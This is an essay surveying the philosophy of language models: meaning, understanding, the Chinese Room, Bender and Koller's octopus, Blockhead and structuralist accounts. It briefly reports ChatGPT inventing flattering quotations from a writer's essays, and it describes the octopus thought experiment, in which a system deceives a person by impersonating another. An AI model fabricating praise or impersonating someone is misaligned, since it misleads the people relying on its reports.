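# Whether Language Models Understand and Mean What They Write

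## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that engineers train to predict the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on language models, and most of what they produce reads like ordinary writing. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether such a system means or understands any of what it writes. As early as the seventeenth century, Descartes held that no machine could arrange words to give a meaningful answer to whatever anyone said to it. Millière and Buckner (2026) observe in their survey of the field, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, that language models now appear to challenge that claim.

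Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, discuss a simple case in which a user asks Claude for the capital of Spain and Claude outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain." This output raises at least four questions, and answering one does not settle the rest.

*Sentence meaning* is what words mean in a language, whoever uses them. Most users would say without hesitation that the sentence has a meaning in English, and Stone and Stojnić agree. They point out that even complaints about chatbots depend on their output having such meaning. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays, and it produced praise for lines that appear in none of them. A reader who calls those quotations fabricated is taking the output to be English sentences about her essays that are false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs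 of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that the output has sentence meaning. On their view, a string of letters has even its literal meaning on a given occasion only through the intentions of whoever produces it. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but can be about part of a car in British English, and the speaker's intention determines which variety is being used. They argue that language models have no such intentions.

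Whether a model means something by a sentence is a question about *speaker meaning*, which is what someone means by using words. In the tradition of the philosopher Paul Grice, speaker meaning depends on a *communicative intention*, the speaker's intention to get something across to a hearer through the utterance. Speaker meaning and sentence meaning can differ in people too. Someone who says "lovely weather" in a downpour means the opposite of the sentence, and a singer who has learned an Italian aria by ear may mean nothing by its lines, even though the lines are meaningful. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) set out the usual criticism of models, which is that a system optimized merely to predict text lacks the components of communicative intentions, such as goals of its own and a grasp of what other people think.

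Do the model's internal states have content? The network computes many numbers as it produces the sentence, and some pattern among them might stand for Madrid or for the relation between a country and its capital. A state with content is about something and can be incorrect, as a map is when it shows a town in the wrong place. Engineers often use "representation" for any pattern that correlates with a feature of the input. Philosophers typically also require that the system uses the pattern and that the pattern can be incorrect, as Millière and Buckner explain in their 2026 survey. A model could have usable representations of Europe's capitals without intending anything by its sentences.

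*Understanding* is the competence to grasp and use words. It differs from speaker meaning because a person can understand a sentence that somebody else utters. Researchers use the word in several ways, which is one reason they misunderstand each other. Test scores do not settle whether a model understands, since it may pass a test because the questions were in its training text, or fail for reasons unrelated to that competence.

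The distinction between *derived* and *original* meaning applies to all of these questions. A road sign warns of a bend because people have given it that meaning, so its meaning is derived. A driver's thought that the road bends seems to be about the road without anyone having to interpret it, and that would be original meaning. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) applies the distinction to language models, using the terms derived and intrinsic "intentionality", the philosophers' word for aboutness. It stays neutral on what intrinsic intentionality consists of and allows that it may be physical, so the distinction does not presuppose an immaterial mind. Someone can therefore accept that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has its usual meaning when Claude writes it, and still hold that this meaning comes entirely from English speakers.

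### How a model produces text

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The fragments need not be meaningful. GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", according to Millière and Buckner's 2024 introduction, and GPT-3 treats 940 as one token but 941 as two, "9" and "41". The network converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises the vectors through many layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's vector with information from other tokens' vectors, weighted by relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can add information from the vector for "class" to the vector for "it".

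From the final vectors the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

This is the probability that a particular token comes next, given all the tokens so far. A program then selects a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the sequence and feeds the longer sequence back into the network. After the question about Spain, "Madrid" might get a high probability. Once "Madrid" is in place, "is" becomes likely, and the cycle repeats until the network produces a marker that ends the answer. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step. No separate component drafts the sentence first and then puts it into words, although the network's internal states may carry information about words still to come.

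Training sets the network's *weights*, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns input into output. In *pretraining*, an algorithm runs the network over a huge corpus of books, websites, articles and computer code, often trillions of words. After each batch of predictions, the algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probabilities the network gives to the tokens that actually came next. The resulting *base model* continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Given a question about Spain's capital, it might well continue with a question about Portugal's. *Post-training* adjusts the weights further. Engineers first use sample conversations, then people's rankings of competing responses and, for tasks such as programming and mathematics, automatic checks of whether an answer is right. The rankings and checks add information that the corpus lacks about whether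 the model's own outputs satisfy a person or pass a test.

The objective used to train a system does not completely describe what the system does. In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that because a model is trained to predict tokens, it only predicts tokens and cannot also reason. This inference also leaves out post-training. Natural selection shaped birds to reproduce, but nobody concludes that reproducing is all they do. Rejecting the inference does not show that models reason or understand. Researchers have to examine trained models to find out whether they do.

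Most current products are more than a bare model. An "agentic" model, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues explain in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, consists of a language model and a *harness*, ordinary computer code that assembles the model's input, processes its output and calls other programs. Several additions matter for the question of meaning:

- Images give a model input that no person has put into words. A photograph of a street in Madrid reaches the network by way of a camera.
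- Tools give its output effects. The harness finds a command in the output, runs a program or a web search, and places the result in the model's next input.
- Memory carries information from one session to another. The weights normally stay fixed while people use a model, so the harness stores notes and inserts them into later inputs.

Even without stored notes, a model can adjust to examples and corrections within a single conversation. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it does not change the model's weights.

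By late 2026, such systems were contributing to work at the limit of human ability. On November 20, the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that encodes the prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof working with Claude, as Maier recounts in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checking programs had accepted it and two other tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement.

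Progress is more uneven on tasks that can't be checked automatically. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update from the evaluation organization METR, that abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast but becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the designs useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

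The Riemann proof narrows the question about understanding but does not answer it. A proof checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so a mathematician can accept the theorem and still deny that Claude understood it. But it is now hard to maintain that a model only looks up stored answers, because nobody had written this answer down.

### Three senses of closure

A language model turns text into text, under constraints (its weights) that it learned largely from text. The phrase "closed under its own constraints" has no settled meaning, so whether it describes such a system depends on what the writer means by it.

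The mathematical sense is the clearest. A set is closed under an operation if applying the operation to its members always gives a member of the set. The natural numbers are closed under addition but not under subtraction, since 1 − 2 is not a natural number. Closure in this sense depends on both the set and the operation, and a larger set may be closed under an operation when a smaller one is not. The integers, which include the negative numbers, are closed under subtraction.

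A system has *closure in text* when all its inputs and outputs are text. A text-only model has this closure by construction, because each generation step adds a token to a finite sequence of tokens and so produces another such sequence. *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* introduces the word "co-text" for what such a system processes, the numerical relationships between pieces of text, and distinguishes it from context in the broad sense, which includes the world that people live in.

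Closure in text is a modest property, though, since a pocket calculator is closed in numerals in the same way. Closure also does not cut a model off causally from the world, because the text people type depends on what they see and want. Image input breaks closure unless the set also includes images. A search tool preserves closure because its results are text, but which text comes back depends on the state of the world.

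A system of signs has *relational closure* when each sign gets its identity only from its relations to the others. Structuralist theories, which descend from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, describe language roughly this way. According to *Computation and its Connotations*, their core thesis is that meaning depends mainly on differences within a system of arbitrary signs.

A text-only model may have relational closure. Its vectors come from which tokens appear near each other in the corpus, and these relations carry a surprising amount of information. In Word2Vec, a word-vector system from 2013, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". It remains open whether a word in a model consists only of such relations, or whether "Madrid" retains some of the connection to a city that it had for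 the people who wrote the corpus.

*Closure of constraints*, or organizational closure, is a concept from theoretical biology. In *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, Montévil and Mossio (2015) define a constraint as something that acts on the processes in an organism while itself staying the same over the relevant stretch of time. Constraints are closed when they depend on one another and help to maintain one another. In an example from *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026), a cell needs properly folded enzymes to maintain its organization, and the enzymes can fold properly only inside an organized cell.

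A language model appears to have no closure of this kind. Its weights shape its output, but its output does not repair or replace the weights, the chips or the power supply, which people and other machines maintain. Rubin and colleagues accept that newer systems partly imitate closure through loops, because tools return feedback, memory carries information forward and training on people's preferences builds stable dispositions. But they argue that information and changes of state circulate in these loops, while the objectives, hardware and energy still come from outside. They also show that the word is easily misunderstood by listing eight notions of closure that biologists, psychologists and cyberneticists have proposed since 1952, which differ over whether information, operations, causes or constraints close.

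This ambiguity confuses arguments about meaning, because closure counts against a model in one sense and in its favor in others. Some critics object that a model is closed within text and never gets from words to things. Others hold that only self-maintaining beings can make sense of anything, and they object that a model's constraints are not closed enough. Structuralists who defend the model can cite relational closure as what makes a language meaningful.

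### What fixes meaning

Which of these properties matters, if any, depends on what makes words and mental states mean what they do. A *theory of what fixes meaning*, or metasemantic theory, tries to explain this, while a semantic theory states what the expressions of a language mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* illustrates the difference with an anthropologist who studies table manners. The anthropologist may record which acts are rude in a certain group, or may ask how acts can come to be rude in any group. Likewise, a semantic theory states that "Madrid" stands for a certain city, and a metasemantic theory tries to explain what makes the word stand for that city.

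People who disagree about Claude's sentence mostly agree on what it means when a Spanish schoolteacher says it in English. They disagree about what gives the teacher's words that meaning, which is the metasemantic question, and about whether Claude's output has the same meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy frames the metasemantic question as one about some person or group whose symbols have meaning. For a language model, we must also ask whether it could be such a person or belong to such a group, or whether it only uses the group's symbols.

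The choice of theory also determines what counts as evidence, as Millière and Buckner stress in their 2026 survey. If a word's history fixes its reference, the origin of the training text matters much more than the model's cleverness. If use in reasoning fixes meaning, what the model does with a sentence after producing it becomes more important.

Four families of theory dominate the debate. *Closure* theories locate meaning in how the parts of a system depend on one another, whether those parts are the signs of a language or the constraints of an organism. *Reference* theories start with the relation between a word and the thing in the world it stands for, and explain that relation by the word's causal history and speakers' intentions. *Inferential role* theories locate meaning in what a sentence follows from, what follows from it and what it rules out. On this view, understanding "Madrid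 is the capital of Spain" involves treating it as incompatible with "Spain has no capital". *Grounding* theories require a connection to the world, through perception, action or a history of selection, that gives a system's symbols or internal states their content without an outside interpreter.

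## Thought experiments about systems that only handle symbols

Philosophers argued about machines that use language long before anyone could build a good one, and they relied heavily on imagined cases. Typically, a person or machine handles symbols so well that outsiders think it understands them, and the author argues that it does not.

### The Chinese Room

The best-known case is the Chinese Room, which Searle (1980) introduced in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He was responding to claims about a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A reader will infer that he did not eat it, and Schank's program could answer questions that required this kind of inference. Searle used the term *strong AI* for the view that a computer running the right program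 literally understands such a story.

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out when others come in, and they identify the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story and another batch questions, and they call what he hands back answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, and he still does not understand a word of Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reconstructs the reasoning roughly as follows:

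1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Searle concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for thinking. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine that does. In 1984 he argued more generally that programs by themselves do not suffice for minds, because programs are purely formal, minds have contents, and syntax (the form of symbols) does not suffice for semantics (their meaning). The philosopher David Chalmers parodied this argument by applying it to recipes. Recipes are also purely formal, and form does not suffice for crumbliness, but following a recipe can produce a crumbly cake. A running computer is likewise a physical system with causes and effects,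 and it may have properties that the program on paper lacks.

Defenders of the *systems reply* reject premise 2 because they think the whole system, not Searle, runs the program and understands Chinese. Searle is only one part of that system, comparable to a computer's processor, and the rulebook and scratch paper are other parts. Searle answers that he could memorize the rules, do every calculation in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not know the Chinese for "hamburger". Critics such as Ned Block respond that memorizing the rules would not make Searle identical with the system. They think his head would instead hold something like two personalities, one of which cannot follow the other's conversation.

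That response leads to the *virtual-mind reply*, an objection to premise 1. Strong AI need not imply that whatever runs the program understands, only that running it creates something that does. The computer scientist John McCarthy made an early version of this objection in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He called the man Mr. Hyde and the process in his head Dr. Jekyll, and held that Hyde did not understand Chinese but Jekyll could, if certain other conditions were met. David Cole later suggested asking the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The answers would not be Searle's and would not reflect his memories or beliefs.

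Searle had considered a similar objection. He answered that the supposed Chinese subsystem knows only which squiggle follows which, whereas the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers. He added that the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that its answers fool native speakers, and that whether this is a good reason is the question at issue. He is right that the objection gives no positive evidence of a second mind. But his own argument requires that there be no second mind, and his ignorance of Chinese does not establish that.

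Defenders of the *robot reply* accept both premises and the conclusion, but deny that the argument extends to a computer with a body, whose cameras and limbs connect its symbols to things. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* applies a similar idea to language models with image input, which can identify an apple through a phone's camera. Searle answered that a camera only sends the room more symbols. Some of the symbols he receives could come from a camera, and some of those he sends out could move a robot's legs, without his knowing either. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this shows only that a man shuffling symbols is the wrong kind of link between a robot and the world, not that every link is wrong.

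Searle's rulebook resembles the AI of 1980 more than it does a language model, and Kim argues in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* (2026) that the thought experiment is persuasive in large part because of this picture. The trolley problem, in which saving five people means killing one, stays the same if a self-driving car replaces the trolley, but Kim argues that the Chinese Room depends on the image of someone leafing through a book. That image carries two assumptions, that a designer wrote the rules in advance for symbols related only as the rules state, and that the system has no access to what kind of processing it is doing. Kim cites experiments suggesting that trained networks depart from both. Instead of asking whether a system understands, Kim would ask how far it captures the structure of the world, how far it models its own states, and whether it has experiences. The man in the room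 has experiences but almost nothing of the other two. A language model may have some of both, but whether it has experiences is an open question.

Kim accepts that this weakens the intuition more than the argument. Since a model's weights normally stay fixed during use, we could give Searle the weights on paper and have him do the arithmetic. The largest version of Llama 2, a 2023 model, has 70 billion weights. At one multiplication per second, he would need more than 2,000 years to produce a single token, and he would learn no Chinese by doing so. However, it is less obvious that nothing in a calculation of that size could amount to understanding.

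### Learning from text alone

Unlike Searle's man, who receives finished rules, a language model has to learn. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad considered someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner never gets from the words to the things they refer to. Harnad concluded that some symbols must be connected to the world through the senses. A model's training corpus is much richer than a dictionary, though, because it also contains stories, arguments, instructions and worked sums.

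In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) imagine a learner with an unlimited supply of conversation. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot connect the words "bear" and "stick" to real bears and sticks, so it cannot help. If A survived long enough, A would discover the deception.

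The story supports two easily confused claims, the first of which is about learning. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is a communicative intention that someone can use e to convey. Understanding is recovering i from e. They also recognize a relation between expressions and their conventional meanings, which must also connect to something outside language. They argue that no amount of training data consisting only of expressions contains enough information to learn either relation.

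They also predict that a system trained only on form will fail a sufficiently sensitive test of its behavior, because people constantly have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. Bender and Koller tried the bear problem on the 2019 model GPT-2, and one of its suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. Given "Three plus five equals" five times, it never produced eight, and they suggested that the sum was beyond any pure language model. Their prediction has not held up well. Current models add without trouble, give sensible advice about bears and, as the Riemann proof showed, can contribute to new mathematics.

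A defender of language models can reply that the octopus argument does not apply to current ones. Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained only to predict text, and they allow that photographs or explicit labels for the relations between sentences could teach some meaning. Most current products have had some additional training of this kind. But it is hard to say how far the exemption extends. Colleagues pointed out to Bender and Koller that public Java code includes unit tests, which state what output a program should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner equipped by its developer to recognize the tests might get at the meaning of Java this way, and they called this partial grounding. Yet a unit test is itself text, and if it provides partial grounding, then a worked sum or a report of what happened when someone struck a match presumably does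 too. It is then no longer clear that an ordinary corpus contains only form.

The claim about learning could be true even if the claim about behavior is false. By 2020, researchers had built translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, without paired translations. Bender and Koller acknowledged that if such systems became as accurate as those trained on pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, and they suggested that accurate translation might then not require understanding. One could also say that arithmetic and advice about bears might not require understanding either. The octopus's failure would then no longer be evidence that it had not learned meaning, and the argument would depend on the definition of meaning and on the premise that text carries too little information about anything outside it.

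### Stored answers and computed answers

In 1981, Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies. A large and clever team works for a very long time to write down a good response to anything a judge might say, and the machine only finds the right entry. Millière and Buckner write in their 2024 introduction that philosophers generally agree this machine, now nicknamed Blockhead, is not intelligent, however well it converses. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behavior as well as on the behavior itself.

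Language models store a good deal of text. Millière and Buckner note that these models can reproduce long copyrighted passages word for word, and that neural networks can memorize millions of examples with random labels, which have no pattern to learn. Millière and Buckner therefore treat the Blockhead explanation as a null hypothesis, one to hold until evidence refutes it.

A language model cannot be a complete lookup table, because the table would be too large. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of 100 tokens. If only one in 10³⁰⁰ of them were a sensible message, the table would still need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Llama 2 has about one weight for every 29 tokens of its training text, which is too few to store even that text in full. The model uses the same weights for every prompt and computes replies to prompts that nobody has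 typed before. Millière and Buckner conclude that it can combine learned patterns into new text. This removes one reason for denying that models understand, but it gives no reason to say that they do, because the man in the Chinese Room also works out his answers step by step.

Another argument against understanding starts from the training objective. Krzanowski (2025) argues in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models* that models optimize prediction without reference to meaning, so the criterion guiding their output is statistical, not semantic. He says that this describes the objective and does not deny that models have structured representations, but he also says that a model lacks any representation of meaning. The objective alone cannot establish that, and supposing otherwise commits the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner describe. The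 inventor Ray Kurzweil has applied the same style of reasoning to people. Brains work by changing the concentrations of neurotransmitters, which are meaningless in themselves, but no one concludes from this that people understand nothing.

### Whether understanding requires consciousness

The man in the room does not experience Chinese sentences as meaning something, the way he experiences English ones. Searle's 1980 argument does not depend on this, and he mentions consciousness only in passing in the paper. By 2010, however, he was describing the argument's conclusion as one about "consciousness or intentionality". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Terry Horgan went further in 2013 and held that original intentionality requires inner states with a felt character.

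Landgrebe and Smith (2023) make a related argument in *Why machines do not understand*. They argue that people produce sentences because they intend something by them. Writing preserves only traces of these intentions, as patterns among words, and a language model learns those patterns. A human reader can restore the meaning by interpreting the text. Landgrebe and Smith think no machine will ever do this, because they hold that will and consciousness cannot be modeled mathematically and that machines will therefore never have them. The argument depends mainly on the claim about mathematical modeling, which they defend in a separate book. They treat intention, will and consciousness together, so a reader could agree that meaning requires intentions and still ask whether the intentions must be conscious.

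In *Understanding without Consciousness*, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi take the opposite view, separating the structure of meaning from conscious access to it. Once mathematicians such as Évariste Galois had defined a group, a kind of algebraic structure, groups had many properties that nobody had yet thought of. A language model, they argue, can likewise respond to relations among concepts without experiencing anything. They agree with Searle that his original room does not understand Chinese, because its rulebook contains no model of how meanings are related. But the example of groups shows only that a structure can have properties that no one is aware of. It does not show that a system that tracks the structure understands it, which their argument requires.

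If understanding requires consciousness, a being that talked and acted exactly like a person but had no experiences would understand nothing, and no conversation could reveal this. Nonzero's essay avoids this problem by defining understanding as information processing functionally comparable to what a human brain does when a person understands. Researchers can investigate understanding in that sense, although Horgan could fairly object that he was asking about a different kind.

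Even if a model were conscious, it might not understand. Krzanowski imagines someone who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copier is conscious, acts on purpose and produces signs that mean something to an Egyptologist, but does not understand them. One clear case like this is enough to show that consciously producing meaningful signs is different from understanding them. Block's machine shows in the same way that good conversation is possible without intelligence. Nobody has to build the machine, because the argument only requires that it could exist.

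A thought experiment cannot show what a particular trained network contains. Paul and Patricia Churchland compared Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. Steven Pinker noted that the magnet's waves are too slow for anyone to see. Working through a network by hand at 2,000 years per token might mislead us in the same way, because it is so slow. Block can say that his machine contains only a table, and Searle can say that his room contains only rules and the shapes of symbols, because they invented these examples. A language model's weights come from training, so nobody can stipulate what they contain.

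## Language as a system of relations closed on itself

Searle's room and Bender and Koller's octopus both rely on the assumption that someone who knows only how symbols relate to one another does not know what they mean. Structuralism, a long tradition in linguistics, rejects this assumption. On its view, a language model does not need to connect words to things, because words in any language get their meaning from their relations to one another within a closed system.

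### From Saussure to word counts

The tradition begins with Saussure's *Course in General Linguistics* (1916), which colleagues compiled from lectures and notes after his death. According to the *Course*, a linguistic sign joins a concept (the signified) to a sound-image (the signifier), the impression a sound makes on the mind. It does not join a name to a thing. The link between concept and sound is arbitrary. The *Course* notes that people express the concept of an ox as b-o-f on one side of a border and o-k-s on the other.

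Saussure held that if no sound is naturally suited to its concept, each sound and each concept is defined by its difference from the others in the system, which he called its value. The blog post *The Differential Nature of Language* (Derrida for Linguists, 2024) quotes his example from pronunciation. A French speaker can pronounce r like the ch in German "Bach", because French does not use that difference to tell words apart, but a German speaker cannot, because German does. Concepts work similarly. French uses "mouton" for both the animal and its meat, while English uses "sheep" for the animal and "mutton" for the meat, so "sheep" covers less than "mouton".

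Saussure's followers often quote his remark that in language there are only differences. The blog post *Difference, Opposition, and Similarity in Saussure's Theory of the Linguistic Sign* (2026) applies this only to sounds and concepts taken separately. A complete sign pairs a sound, called the signifier, with a concept. That matters for language models because a corpus contains only the signifiers.

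In the 1950s, linguists turned a related idea into a method. As Alvarado (2024) recounts in *What Large Language Models Know*, Zellig Harris proposed describing a language entirely by which elements occur near which others, and J. R. Firth wrote that you know a word by the company it keeps. Their idea is now called the *distributional hypothesis*. CUHK's lecture slides *Vector Semantics and Embeddings* (2022) define it as a link between similarity in how words are distributed and similarity in what they mean. For example, "oculist" and "eye-doctor" both tend to occur near "eye" and "examined". Because this is only a link, the neighbors of a word might be like the height of the mercury in a thermometer, which tracks the temperature but isn't the temperature. They might be good evidence of the word's meaning without being its meaning.

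### Four words in numbers

The counts below illustrate what the method captures. They come from *Vector Semantics (Jurafsky Martin)*, notes on Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025). Each number is how many times the word at the top occurs near the word on the left, for instance within four words of it.

| | computer | data | result | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
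| cherry | 2 | 8 | 9 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1670 | 1683 | 85 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3325 | 3982 | 378 | 5 | 13 |

Each row is a vector, so "strawberry" becomes (0, 0, 1, 60, 19). To compare two vectors v and w, we can use the cosine of the angle between them, which Singh (2024) defines in *Natural Language Processing* as their inner product divided by their lengths:

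cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

For "cherry" and "strawberry", the inner product is 2×0 + 8×0 + 9×1 + 442×60 + 25×19 = 27,004. The vectors have lengths of about 442.9 and 62.9, and dividing the inner product by both gives a cosine of 0.97. Because counts are never negative, the cosine runs from 0 for words that share no neighbors to 1 for words with the same neighbors in the same proportions. "Digital" and "information" score 0.996. The four pairs that combine a fruit with a computing word all score below 0.02.

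The calculation has sorted the words correctly without any information about fruit or computers. Because it divides by vector length, it is also unaffected by "cherry" having many more neighbors in the table than "strawberry". But it does not show how the words in a pair are related. "Digital" and "information" score higher than the two fruits, although one is an adjective, the other is a noun, and their meanings differ. The cosine would be just as high for synonyms, opposites or two kinds of berry if they appeared alongside the same words.

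Nothing in the table connects the word "pie" with pies, either. If we replaced every word with a code number, all six cosines would stay the same. The pattern would fit any other set of things related in the same way, and there is a proof that structure alone does not determine what words refer to.

Real systems use the same principle on a larger scale. They compress the counts, or train a network to predict neighboring words, and end up with perhaps 200 numbers for each of 200,000 words. Alvarado describes one such table, in which the words closest to "queen" include "princess", "king", "coronation" and "crown". The philosopher Peter Wolfendale writes in *Computation and its Connotations* that two networks that start from different random weights and train on the same corpus tend to arrive at the same relative positions, though the numbers differ. Saussure would have predicted roughly this,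 since on his account only the differences between words matter.

Vromen (2024), in *Language Models as Semiotic Machines*, takes the parallel further and proposes that a word's vector is its signified, which would supply the missing half of the sign. But for Saussure the signified was a concept in the minds of a community of speakers, while the vector summarizes where signifiers occur. Critics of language models dispute whether such a summary can serve as a concept, so the proposal restates the structuralist position more than it supports it.

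### Three structuralist accounts of language models

Leif Weatherby, a professor of German at New York University, thinks that language models have largely confirmed structuralism. In *Language Machines* (2025), he treats language as "an internally structured web of signs" and denies that reference is its primary function. In an interview with Robin Manley, he said that the whole system determines meaning and that reference is one of the local functions it gives rise to. He thinks words do refer, but can do so only because they already have places in the system.

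Part of Weatherby's case, as Wolfendale summarizes it, comes from Claude Shannon's theory of information. Ordinary language, unlike a random string of letters, is partly predictable from what came before. After "Beware of the", the word "dog" is likely and "step" is possible. These probabilities reflect both grammar, which calls for a noun, and the fact that dogs are the kind of thing people need to beware of. Weatherby concludes that the statistics already contain relations of meaning, and that a model trained on the statistics acquires those relations.

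He also points out that neither teachers nor software can reliably distinguish a model's writing from a person's, and takes this as evidence that models have captured language "along its most essential axis", though he adds that they have not captured intelligence. The evidence is weaker than he suggests. A shopkeeper may be unable to tell a forged banknote from a real one, but the real one has its value because of the bank that issued it. Likewise, models could match every pattern in human writing even if its meaning came from something else.

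M. Beatrice Fazi, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, argues in *The Computational Search for Unity* (2024) that models produce language by synthesis, Kant's term for the mind's activity of combining many representations into one whole. A model can connect English "sea" with Italian "mare" but cannot connect either word with childhood summers by the Mediterranean. Fazi accepts that the model's words therefore lack reference, but argues that it still builds a representational reality, "not the world as such but a world", out of vectors and their relations.

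In *LLMs show language does not describe reality* (2026), the cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz imagines that archaeologists find clay tablets in an unknown script and that someone writes an algorithm that predicts the right side of each tablet from the left. He argues that language is self-predicting in the same way. A model places "red" near "orange", "blood", "firetruck" and "stop", and each word's position consists only of its relations to other positions, with "no content at the address". Since these relations are enough to produce fluent speech, Barenholtz proposes that human language works this way too. On his view, the meaning of a sentence lies in what it generates, which may be more language, mental images or coordinated action.

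The tablets do not support so strong a conclusion. Suppose the left side of each one lists deliveries of barley and the right side gives the total. An algorithm could then predict the right side perfectly because the scribes were describing barley, so predictable text can still describe things. Language models do show that a system can continue text well without perceiving what the text is about. Few people expected this before 2020, but it leaves open how words work for speakers who do perceive things.

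These three writers agree that a model's words form a system with its own internal order, but they disagree about reference. Weatherby treats reference as a product of the system, Fazi thinks human language has it but models do not, and Barenholtz thinks language never depended on it. Critics sometimes overestimate how much the three claim about understanding. Weatherby sets the question aside as one about cognition, and Fazi expressly reserves judgment.

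### Closure without sense

A theory from sociology gives a more definite answer. Niklas Luhmann called a system *operationally closed* if its operations connect only to other operations of the same system. Thoughts lead to further thoughts and never leave the mind that has them, and communications in a society likewise lead to further communications. Luhmann took the idea from biologists who study how organisms maintain themselves, but his systems do not have to be alive.

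Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher (2025), in *From intelligence to autopoiesis*, apply Luhmann's theory to language models. They agree with Bender and Koller that models do not generate meaning, but reject the usual reason, that models cannot check their words against the world. According to Luhmann, minds can't step outside their own operations either, and what we experience as resistance from the world is a conflict among those operations. If he is right, lack of access to the world does not distinguish models from people.

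Zönnchen and colleagues argue that models lack *re-entry*. Any system draws a boundary between itself and its environment simply by operating. Re-entry occurs when the system uses that distinction within its own operations, as a person does in thinking "that was only my impression". The immune system distinguishes the body's cells from invaders but does not observe itself doing so, so it has no re-entry. Luhmann also held that making sense of something means selecting one possibility while others remain open. An ordinary program follows its instructions and could not have done otherwise. Zönnchen and colleagues think neural networks are a new case, because their training data contain the results of countless selections that a society has already made. The models take over these selections without making sense of them, and users then interpret the output.

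So closure is not enough for sense, even in a theory that makes it essential to minds. But the evidence that models lack re-entry is thin. A model reasoning step by step may write "Is this step correct?" and then revise its answer. Zönnchen and colleagues reply that the model does not really ask itself anything, since the question is only the most plausible continuation. That comes close to Millière and Buckner's redescription fallacy. A sentence can be a likely continuation and also function as a check, if what follows depends on the result. Zönnchen and colleagues do allow that this is a rudimentary kind of self-reference, and they don't rule out re-entry in a future model. Experiments on a present model's internal states are needed to find out whether it keeps track of the difference between its own text and a user's.

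### One world or several

Shane Denson, a media theorist, accepts much of Fazi's account but objects to its idea of a separate world. In *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, he adapts the philosopher Donald Davidson's 1974 argument against the view that people in different cultures or scientific eras might have conceptual schemes too different to translate into each other. Davidson argued that we have no reason to regard something as a language unless we can translate much of it. To translate it, we have to assume that its speakers agree with us about most things, because we can identify particular disagreements only against that background. We could therefore never discover a language that was wholly about some other world.

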